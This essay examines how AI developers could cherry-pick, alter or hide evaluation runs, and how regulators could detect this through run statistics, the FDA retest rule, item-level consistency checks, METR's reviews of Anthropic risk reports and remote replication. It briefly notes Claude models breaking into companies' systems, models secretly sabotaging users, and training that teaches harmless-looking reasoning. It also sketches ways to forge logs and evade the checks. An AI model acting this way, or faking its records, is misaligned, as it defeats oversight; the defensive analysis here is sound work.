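Experiments with repeated runs mostly look like the mixed case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each AI agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% on average with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with 2.1 under the binomial model. Its lowest run scored 28.8%, about a point below what the formula for ten runs predicts, so luck can move a developer's score further from the mean than the formula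 suggests. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, because small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and groups requests were enough to change what the agent did.

The share of borderline tasks differs widely between tests. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 coding scenarios, and the model passed 16 of them in some runs but not others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. A dishonest developer who repeated that test would have very little variation to exploit. To judge how much a developer could have raised a score by choosing which results to report, a regulator needs the results for each task from several runs, because a single total does not show how many tasks were borderline.

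The binomial figure applies when each run uses a newly drawn set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation that comes from answering the same questions again from the variation that comes from drawing a particular set of questions. Reruns on fixed questions show only the first kind. If a developer drew 100 fresh tasks from a large pool for every run and reported the most convenient set, the scores would vary as much as the binomial model predicts, and the 70% in the example would apply.

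### Choosing the conditions

A developer can change a score much more by choosing the test conditions than by repeating the test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 with two agent programs, which supply a model's instructions and tools. The model solved 63.5% of the problems with one and 34.9% with the other. That gap is about twenty times the variation between identical runs, so no realistic number of repeats could produce it. Lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

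The scoring rule can change the score as much, even without any new runs. DeepSWE-preview, run with the agent program it was trained with, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. The score is 52.9% if a problem counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. A developer could defend each figure, since each measures something different. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that picking the best run after seeing the results has a similar effect to allowing several attempts, but without telling the reader.

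*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists prompts, temperatures, judges and scoring methods among the sources of error that evaluators treat as implementation details and leave hidden. Five prompts, three sets of tools and two scorers make thirty combinations. Developers try such combinations in ordinary work, but their report is misleading if they choose one for its score and do not mention the others.

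### Pushing scores up and pushing them down

The same arithmetic applies whether a developer wants a higher or a lower score, and which one it wants depends on the claim. High scores on coding or conversation help to sell a model. On a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, a low score keeps the model below the threshold that would require stronger safeguards. On other safety tests, such as one that measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer wants a high score.

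Documented cases of selective reporting involve scores that developers wanted to be high. These cases show that companies can report selectively and sometimes do, but they are indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests, where developers may want low scores. Lowering a score is also technically easier than raising one, because a missing tool or a short time limit is enough.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

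The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by the company LMArena. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million such contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They also identified unreleased models that companies were testing under other names by sampling live contests. Meta had 27 on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Companies could see the private scores and publish only the model they preferred.

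To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation. The paper's text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten.

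LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. The paper disclosed that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the ranking. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

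Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain comes from different values of the standard deviation, *s*. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies an *s* of about 27 points, while LMArena's figure implies about 5. The margins of error on the identical copies imply about 11, if they are the usual 95% intervals. With an *s* of 11, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of luck alone. But the overlapping margins don't make selection harmless, because picking the best score exploits differences that are due to chance.

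LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually remove the lucky part of its score. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A score in a safety report gets no such correction unless somebody runs the test again. New votes do not remove any advantage that comes from real differences between variants. That advantage misleads users if the company releases a different variant from the one that earned the score.

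In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, customised to appeal to human voters, in LMArena's ranking. It debuted in second place, according to the copy of The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what LMArena expected. The version that Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd a few days later, although The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

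A separate rumour held that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported. His denial did not address whether Meta had chosen different models for different tests. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he was leaving on poor terms and had recently claimed almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

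Some disputes are about test conditions. Reiter (2025) describes an outside researcher who ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had adjusted the test, which Reiter thought might be justifiable, but the change made comparison with other models meaningless.

### How many hidden runs a result can survive

A regulator rarely knows how many runs a developer made, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden attempts would be enough to undermine a published result. They use Meta's 27 variants as a reference. Because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, Yang and Chen estimate that the 27 are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. They also examined 394 claims on another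 ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that a model was better than the one directly below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to support the claim even if the developer had made only one attempt.

The same approach works for a danger threshold. If a model's true score is exactly on the threshold, one run has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations below it and a 0.13% chance of scoring at least three below. To keep the chance of such a misleading result under 5%, the developer can have made at most 2 independent runs if the required margin is two standard deviations, and at most 37 if it is three. A regulator that cannot count the runs can therefore demand a wider margin. But the margin protects only against repeated runs under the same settings. A developer that switched to a weaker agent program could get a score low enough to meet the margin in one run. Yang and Chen's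 method has a similar limit, because it does not cover variants that a developer creates in response to earlier scores.

### The drug rule for setting a result aside

Honest developers also need to repeat tests. A server may fail halfway through a run, so that the model's tools stop working and failures are recorded that the model didn't cause. A scorer may mark correct answers wrong because of their format. Staff may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities (elicitation) after a first run that underrated it. A ban on reruns would therefore leave the regulator with worse evidence.

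Drug regulators had to distinguish honest retests from the kind that Able Laboratories used to hide failures. The American rule for doing this came from a lawsuit against Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker. FDA inspectors had criticised the company in 1989 for, among other things, not explaining its retests. In 1992 the government asked a federal court to make Barr suspend, recall or revise many of its products. The government argued that a batch fails after one failing result unless the company can show that the result is invalid, while Barr argued that a batch fails only if further testing confirms the result.

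In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey called it extreme to reject a batch over one failing tablet in a million, but ruled that a company could not simply test again. The analyst must first report the result. A supervisor must then go through the notebook, the calculations and the instrument with the analyst and record the review in writing. If the review finds that the analyst made an error, the result of a limited retest can replace the original. If the review is inconclusive, the company must do enough testing to establish whether the failure was an anomaly, and must decide in advance when testing stops. The court thought that passing three retests out of four would not be enough, but that seven out of eight might be.

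The FDA soon wrote the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. BioPharm International blamed the court's "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response for turning a minor quality-control problem into a major one. The FDA issued fuller guidance in 2006 and revised it in 2022, mainly to update terms and clarify the advice on averages and outliers.

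Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a laboratory may invalidate a result only if it observes and documents an event that could reasonably have caused that result. It then reports the retest in place of the original, but keeps the original data and an explanation. If it finds no error, it must report all the results and consider them together, because it has no scientific basis for preferring the passing retests. It must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results. An analyst who knows a test has gone wrong should not finish it just to see the outcome. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require a written investigation of every failing result.

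The guidance still leaves room for judgement. In one of its examples, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount, and a first test gives 89.5%. Seven retests all give between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a full investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory. In that case, the company might reasonably release the batch. The guidance is stricter about averages, because results of 80, 85 and 105, which suggest an unreliable measurement, have the same average as results of 89, 90 and 91.

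### A rule for AI runs

The main principle also applies to AI evaluation. A developer should find and document a cause before excluding a run.

1. Before the first scored run, the developer records the model version, tasks, settings, scoring method, number of runs and the way it will combine them. It labels short trial runs as trials.
2. The developer lists every run that starts, including those that crash or that somebody stops.
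3. The developer sets a run aside only for a specific fault that the records show and that could have changed the score. It keeps the log and states the reason.
4. The replacement run corrects the fault and changes nothing else.
5. A run with no documented fault counts towards the result, however surprising its score.

How a developer should handle a legitimate rerun depends on the reason for it. After a server failure, the developer can repeat the affected tasks, provided it repeats all of them and not only those with inconvenient results. A scoring bug seldom requires a new run, because the developer can rescore the saved transcripts from every run and report both sets of scores. If the developer reruns the evaluation with better elicitation, the earlier run is still an accurate measurement of the model under weaker conditions, so the developer should report the new results as a separate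 series beside the old one. For a dangerous capability, the regulator should normally rely on the higher score.

The drug rule needs changing for AI evaluations. It requires an investigation when a result fails, which is reasonable in a laboratory where, as the FDA expects, errors are rare. Faults in AI evaluations are common and can raise or lower the score. A developer that looks for faults only after an alarming score will find the bugs that made the model look dangerous and miss those that made it look safe. The remaining results will be biased even if every discarded run had a genuine fault. The developer should therefore apply the same checks to every run, preferably through staff who have not seen the scores.

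AI scores also vary more by chance than the drug results in the FDA's example. Those retests differed by 0.3 points, so a result more than nine points away probably had a cause, whereas an AI run just over the threshold may be due to luck alone. When drug results fall on both sides of a limit and all lie within the method's normal variation, the FDA advises companies to treat the average as failing, even if it is within the limit. Following this advice for AI would penalize developers for testing thoroughly. Under the binomial model, an AI with a true score of 20% on 100 tasks would reach the 25% threshold at least once in ten runs about 76% of the time, so its developer would do better to run the test only once.

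A fairer rule would require the average of all planned runs to be below the threshold by a margin that allows for variation between runs and the choice of tasks. The number of runs should depend on how close the score is likely to be to the threshold. A power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), based on ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, found that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a one-point improvement about 36.

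Official guidance for AI evaluations is still at an early stage. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

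A written rule requiring developers to list every run would mainly help with those that are careless or tempted to explain away a bad score. It would also make a breach easier to prove, because a developer that had promised to follow it could not later call a missing run an informal trial. But a developer willing to hide a run could leave it off the list, and the regulator would then need an independent record, such as the log of computing jobs, to discover it.

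## Checking the submitted files from a distance

A regulator usually receives the developer's files long before it has an independent record to compare them with. A desk reviewer can still ask, in order, whether anyone could check each claim, whether the numbers agree with each other, whether the item-level data (the result for every question in every run) look real, whether the transcripts support the scores, and what is missing. The first two checks need little more than the report, and the rest need raw files.

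### Claims that nobody could check

In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators to see whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Chaudhury graded the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility and found that only 21% were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

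All three problems could affect the developer that tested its model on 200 questions about faulty virus protocols and reported a score of 58%. The claim "adds little to the existing risk" is ambiguous unless the developer states in its report what the existing risk is. The score is incomplete without the number of attempts and the marking rules, and nobody outside the developer can reproduce it without the questions.

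Chaudhury presented the audit as a proof of concept, and a claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true. A regulator that can demand the protocol and the questions is also better placed to verify a claim than a member of the public. It should settle the meaning of any ambiguous wording in the claim before it opens the files. Otherwise the developer can choose whichever meaning the data support.

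The reviewer then needs to know which file supports which number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, comes with a "claim ledger" that links every number in the text to a line in a frozen file. A regulator could require developers to submit a similar ledger, which would save its staff days of searching. However, a ledger is only an index. According to the audit's disclosure, independent human verification of its contents is partial.

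Some claims cannot be checked, whatever the developer sends. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers training data disclosure, recommends that rules not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a process to support verification. It also expresses doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies have the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. The recommendation on unverifiable disclosures also suits evaluation evidence. If a law requires developers to state how many runs they made but gives the regulator no way to count them, it burdens honest developers without preventing dishonest ones from reporting a false number.

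### Numbers that cannot all be right

Simple arithmetic rules out some results. A score on 200 questions, each attempted once and marked right or wrong, must be a multiple of 0.5%, so 58.3% is impossible. An average of three such runs could be 58.3%, which is 350 correct answers out of 600. Psychologists call this the GRIM test and use it on averages in published papers. Chaudhury's figure passes, because 13 claims out of 61 is 21.3%. A figure of 22% would have failed, since 13 claims round to 21% and 14 to 23%. For scores reported to one decimal place, the test is useless with 1,000 attempts or more, because every percentage is possible.

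A reported margin of error must also be consistent with the score. A score of 58% on 200 questions, with one attempt each, has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, if the calculation treats the questions as a random sample. A developer that reports a standard error of 1.2 points has either used another method or made a mistake, and the reviewer should ask which.

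Scores from repeated attempts constrain each other too. Suppose a developer tries every task five times and reports three figures: the share of tasks solved at least once (*B*), the share solved every time (*A*) and the average score (*M*). The tasks solved only some of the time make up a share *B* − *A*, and the model solved each of them between one and four times out of five. The average must therefore satisfy

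*A* + 0.2(*B* − *A*) ≤ *M* ≤ *A* + 0.8(*B* − *A*).

For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues reported 52.9% for at least one success, 15.5% for five successes and 34.4% on average. Given the first two figures, the formula allows any average between 23.0% and 45.4%, so the three are compatible.

Most failures of these tests will have innocent causes. A developer may have dropped faulty questions, given partial credit or rounded twice. Anyone who invents a complete set of answers and calculates the totals from them can also pass the tests easily. The tests are most likely to catch someone who has changed one number in the report and forgotten the others that depend on it.

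The reviewer should also compare documents written at different times. The FDA caught Ranbaxy's contradictory corrections this way. An AI developer describes the same model in a system card, a risk report, answers to regulators and, if it sells shares, filings for investors. The people who write these documents may have different reasons to emphasise or play down what the model can do.

### Signs of invention in item-level data

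A person who needs five runs and has only one may copy it and change some of the scores. Software can easily detect this copying. When a model writes long answers with some randomness in its choice of words, two answers rarely match word for word, so long identical passages in different runs need an explanation. Matching answers can have innocent causes, since evaluation software can store an answer and reuse it to save money, and short multiple-choice answers are bound to repeat. Repeated request identifiers or timings that match to the millisecond are harder to explain.

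Invented data may also vary too little. People who make up repeated measurements tend to keep them close to the result they want. A small spread between runs is weak evidence of falsification by itself, because some models perform very consistently, as GPT-6 Astra did on its computer-use tasks. The reviewer should compare the spread of the totals with the variation in the individual answers.

Suppose the developer submits five runs of the virus test with scores of 57.5%, 58%, 58%, 58.5% and 58.5%. In the item-level file, the model answers 40 of the 200 questions correctly in one or four of the five runs, another 40 in two or three, and the remaining 120 in all or none. If a question has *k* correct answers in *n* runs, its estimated variance is *k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 0.2 for each question in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The variances sum to 40 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3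 = 20, so the number of correct answers should have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions (2.2 percentage points). The standard deviation of the five reported scores is only 0.4 points. If the questions vary independently, five honest runs would be at least this close together about 0.2% of the time.

This pattern could arise if someone chose the totals first and then scattered correct answers among the questions to match. A forger who knows about the test can avoid the pattern by simulating each answer separately. A regulator that receives only the five totals cannot run the test.

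Honest submissions will also contain unusual results. A reviewer who applies fifty independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, has about a 40% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. The regulator should therefore choose its main tests before it sees the files, and treat an alarm as a reason to ask for more records.

### Copied data in equivalence trials

Drug regulators have used this kind of analysis on equivalence trials, which Cetero ran for generic drug companies. In a typical trial, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and brand-name products on separate occasions. Staff draw blood many times after each dose, and a laboratory measures the drug in every sample. Each volunteer's results for one dose form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body removes it. The company compares the height of the peak and the area under the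 curve for the two products. For each measure, regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the products to lie within 80% to 125%.

A laboratory that expects a trial to fail can dilute a volunteer's unfavorable samples or replace them with someone else's. Volunteers absorb and remove drugs at different rates, and measurement adds small errors, so two people should seldom have drug-concentration curves that nearly match at every time point. A trial with 24 volunteers and two doses produces 48 curves, which a computer can compare in 1,104 pairs from different people. If one pair in a thousand looked alike by chance, an honest trial would contain about one such pair. Several close matches in one trial, or the same fault in trials for different customers, are much harder to explain by chance.

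The FDA built a program called DABERS to search equivalence data for anomalies, and the researcher Anders Fuglsang has published methods for detecting manipulation. These tools are useful partly because companies must submit the concentration for every sample. A reviewer who had only the average ratio and its confidence interval would have nothing to compare.

In the best-known recent cases, though, inspectors often found the problem first.

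| Laboratory | What regulators objected to | Visit or data analysis first? |
|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Heart traces from one volunteer presented as those of others | Visit, by French inspectors in 2014 |
| Panexcell, Mumbai | Unreliable study data | In Europe a visit, by Austrian and German inspectors. The FDA later cited both inspections and data analysis. |
| Synchron, Ahmedabad | Unreliable study data | Unclear. The FDA cited both. |
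| Synapse Labs, Pune | Irregular study data and weak control of computer systems | Visit, by Spanish inspectors |

GVK's heart traces were a safety check on the volunteers and did not measure the drug in their blood. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) nevertheless recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on GVK's trials. It reasoned that the manipulation had gone on for years and involved several staff, which cast doubt on everything else the site had done. An experienced reader might have noticed the resemblance remotely, but only by asking for copies of the traces, which did not affect the main result.

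Remote review played a larger part in the FDA's decisions on Panexcell and Synchron in September 2021. The agency had inspected the laboratories and analysed data submitted in several applications, and it told drug makers to repeat their studies elsewhere. Inspectors see how one laboratory works, but a regulator also holds that laboratory's results for many customers, who never see each other's files. The Spanish inspection brought Synapse to the attention of European regulators. In December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending many of the medicines Synapse had tested, and the FDA rejected its studies the following year.

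AI regulators do not yet have an archive like this. They also know less than pharmacologists do about what normal results look like. Pharmacologists have studied blood curves for decades, but each new AI model may behave differently from the last. However, a regulator with access to a model can produce its own comparison data in an afternoon by running the same questions many times, which a drug reviewer cannot do with volunteers.

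### Reading the transcripts

Once the numbers have passed, the reviewer checks them against what the model wrote. Suppose the true score on the virus test was 62%, and the developer lowered it to 58% by changing eight marks from correct to incorrect. The submission now has 116 answers marked correct and 84 marked wrong. If the reviewer reads 50 of the 200 transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one altered mark is about 90%. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer benefits from a lower score, so the reviewer can sample only the answers marked wrong and get the same chance by reading 20 of the 84.

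A reviewer may look at an altered mark without realising that it was altered. Two experts may disagree about whether a description of a laboratory procedure is good enough, so a single disputed answer proves nothing. The reviewer should mark the answers without seeing the developer's marks and then check whether the disagreements mostly run in one direction, since honest errors should raise some marks and lower others. An AI scorer can mark all 200 answers cheaply, though it may have the same faults as the scorer that the developer used.

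Transcripts also show why the model failed. If 30 of the 84 wrong answers were refusals, the model got 116 right out of the 170 questions it tried to answer, or 68%. That is close to the expert baseline of 70%, so most of the reassuring gap in the developer's comparison disappears. The reviewer should count refusals, tool errors and answers cut off by a length limit separately, and compare the totals with the test conditions described in the report.

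A developer may also have overlooked something in its own files. Anthropic had transcripts of Claude models breaking into real companies' systems for months before it noticed the break-ins. A regulator that had received those transcripts would have had the evidence, but someone would still have had to find it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public record of desk review at a frontier developer comes from METR, which has examined a series of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's staff read documents, asked questions and held some interviews, so their work went slightly beyond checking submitted files. They aimed to judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions.

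METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might secretly work against their users. METR received the report with and without redactions, a draft internal critique and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that METR knew of every tool or technique needed to bring out the model's best performance. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, and asked to interview staff who had not seen them, to compare the two accounts.

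METR's questions changed at least one of Anthropic's answers. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had accepted the completed form without asking questions would have recorded a false statement made in good faith.

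By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee to cross-check Anthropic's account, and that person's account did not substantially conflict with it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between one model and the next. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

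A review published in May 2026 found a more specific error. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers implying a higher risk, and Anthropic had contacted them again. It said they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

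However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had, as METR put it, counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the accurate summary, which is that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic. The published sentence was plausible and consistent with the number of participants, and no test of the report alone would have exposed the error. A table of each participant's first and final answers would have revealed it immediately.

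METR could find a larger problem by reading the questionnaire. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%, so even sixteen such answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested that it was meant to rule the danger out, and Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees.

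METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it could automate a risky field of science. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have this evidence and would have to rely on the submission that METR found inadequate.

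Later reviews varied in depth. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own. A reviewer can run many consistency checks on that many scores, but they all came from Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October 2026 review of the section on misalignment relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and redacted nothing.

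### Public and private versions

METR drew on much more material for the assessments it published in November 2026. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with researchers, and METR read both the public and the private version of the company's August risk report. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" how far AI development at Anthropic was accelerating.

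*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports of how much AI had accelerated its research. The public report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording is true of 1.97, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

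A regulator could find differences like this with little effort by requiring the internal version of every published safety report and comparing the two line by line. The method fails if the developer writes a reassuring internal version as well. That would be risky for the developer, because its own staff use internal documents to make decisions, and many of them would know that the figures were wrong.

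Readers of METR's assessment could not repeat METR's work because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say whether redactions had affected its findings, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

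That judgement had a large effect on the result. METR's main statistical analysis found that capability scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR preferred a figure of about two partly because of evidence the public cannot see. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A regulator that receives an outside evaluator's report should look for such a statement, and ask to see the redacted evidence if the conclusions depend on it.

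METR's reviews show that reviewers who keep asking questions can get an answer corrected and find a miscount or a misleading choice of words. The reviews provide little evidence about detecting fraud. Anthropic had volunteered for them, answered most questions and could decline requests for data. It also supplied the facts that led to two of the corrections. A company that wanted to deceive METR would have described the survey as complete and not mentioned the missing answer.

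### Runs that are missing from the folder

The last step is to look for what the developer left out. Careless removal leaves clues. The report may give an average of three runs when the folder contains two, or a retry may refer to an earlier attempt that is missing. The stated computing costs may be too high for the runs submitted, or the files may skip a week when the team was supposedly testing. The evaluation program Inspect names its log files by time, task and a random identifier, so a reviewer can't detect a missing file from a gap in serial numbers.

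If a developer removes a run cleanly and adjusts the report to match, a reviewer cannot detect the deletion from the remaining files. Suppose one developer makes two runs and submits both, while another makes three, deletes the one with the alarming score and submits the other two. The two folders could be identical, in which case no test of the files could distinguish the two developers, even with better statistics.

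When a developer keeps several of the most convenient runs, their scores may be close together, which is weak evidence of selection. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the three lowest of ten runs lie on average 1.54*s*, 1.00*s* and 0.66*s* below the mean. Three runs in exactly those positions would have a standard deviation of only 0.44*s*. But about 18% of honest sets of three runs are at least that close together, so the reviewer could not draw a conclusion from the spread. A single submitted run has no spread to examine. The reviewer can use repeated runs to calculate how much a hidden run could have changed the result, but not to determine whether one existed.

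Testing into compliance is safer for a dishonest developer than inventing data when the reviewer has only the developer's files, because every submitted transcript is real, the marks are correct and the variation is natural. The same was true of many passing results in Able Laboratories' annual reports, and the FDA's desk reviewers did not have the database that held the failures.

### Whether more raw data would help

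A good reason to demand raw data anyway is that each additional record makes a consistent lie harder to maintain. Changing one score in a summary takes a few seconds. If the developer must also submit item-level results, transcripts, scorers' explanations, timings and counts of the text processed, it has to change all of them and keep them consistent. Forgers overlook things, as when nobody at Cetero altered the door-card records and Ranbaxy sent the FDA two versions of the same history. A larger forgery may also need more people, any of whom could report it. Once a developer has submitted detailed files, it also cannot easily give a different account later.

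The argument is stronger for altered results than for invented ones, because an AI developer is unusually well equipped to fabricate evidence. Its models can write thousands of plausible transcripts. It can also run the test on a weaker model and label the log with the stronger model's name, so that only the name is false. The timings, text counts and variation between runs would come from a real run. An Inspect log would look normal unless the timings or writing style were wrong for the stronger model.

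More detail also doesn't help reviewers detect a run that the developer left out. Deleting a run removes its transcripts, timings and marks together, so it leaves no contradictions for the developer to fix. Fuller logs of the submitted runs make those runs more credible but don't show that they are the only ones.

A regulator that collects raw data becomes a target for thieves, because transcripts of dangerous-capability tests may contain hazardous instructions and internal records may contain commercial secrets like those Anthropic redacted from METR's work. The regulator also needs staff or software to read the files, because a developer gains credibility by submitting evidence even if nobody examines it.

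A regulator should therefore ask for two kinds of data. Item-level results and transcripts let it test the runs it knows about for copying, unnatural variation and altered marks. To look for other runs, it needs records that cover the whole testing period and were kept for another purpose, such as computing job schedules or bills for rented machines. Tamper-evident logs, which expose later changes, can also work if the developer sets them up before testing starts. The regulator should get bills directly from the cloud provider, since the developer could edit its own copies. If the developer owns its data centres, the regulator has no outside provider to ask.

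## Testing the model and securing its records from a distance

A regulator that doubts a score can also test the model itself. In *remote replication*, the reviewer reruns some or all of an evaluation through an interface, usually an API (a connection through which a program sends prompts to a model and receives its answers). The model stays on the developer's computers, but the developer cannot bias the reviewer's result by deleting runs from its own evaluation.

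### How closely a rerun should match

Suppose a reviewer reruns the virus test, on which the developer reported 58% from one run of 200 questions. The answers in the earlier example implied a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points between runs on the same questions. The table shows the ranges around the developer's score that would contain about 95% of honest reruns.

| What the reviewer runs | Difference that chance allows |
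|---|---|
| The same 200 questions, once | 6 points |
| The same 200 questions, ten times, averaged | 5 points |
| 50 of the 200 questions, once, compared with the developer's marks on those 50 | 12 points |
| 200 new questions of the same kind, once | 10 points |

Ten reruns are only slightly better than one, because the developer's single run is still uncertain. Rerunning a quarter of the questions saves money but would detect only a large falsification.

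Replication is also poor at exposing a developer that ran the test ten times and reported the lowest score. If the model's true average is 61.4%, the lowest of ten runs will typically be about 58%. A reviewer who averages ten runs will get about 61%, and chance could explain the difference. The pattern is clearer across several tests. If the developer reported the lowest of ten runs on each of ten tests, the reviewer's average would be higher than the reported score on all ten about nine times in ten, compared with about once in a thousand times if the developer had run each test once and reported the result. The reviewer must use the developer's settings for this comparison, because a better agent program would also raise every score.

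Even if the reviewer cannot prove that the developer hid runs, the regulator can rely on its own figure of 61% instead of the developer's 58%. Replication therefore limits the damage from selective reporting, at least for tests the reviewer has the resources to repeat.

If the scores agree, the model behind the interface performs about as reported under the chosen settings, but those settings may not bring out its full ability. For example, a reviewer who copies a tight limit on answer length will reproduce the low score it causes. The reviewer should run the test once with the developer's settings, to check the report, and again with the best settings available, to measure the danger the model poses.

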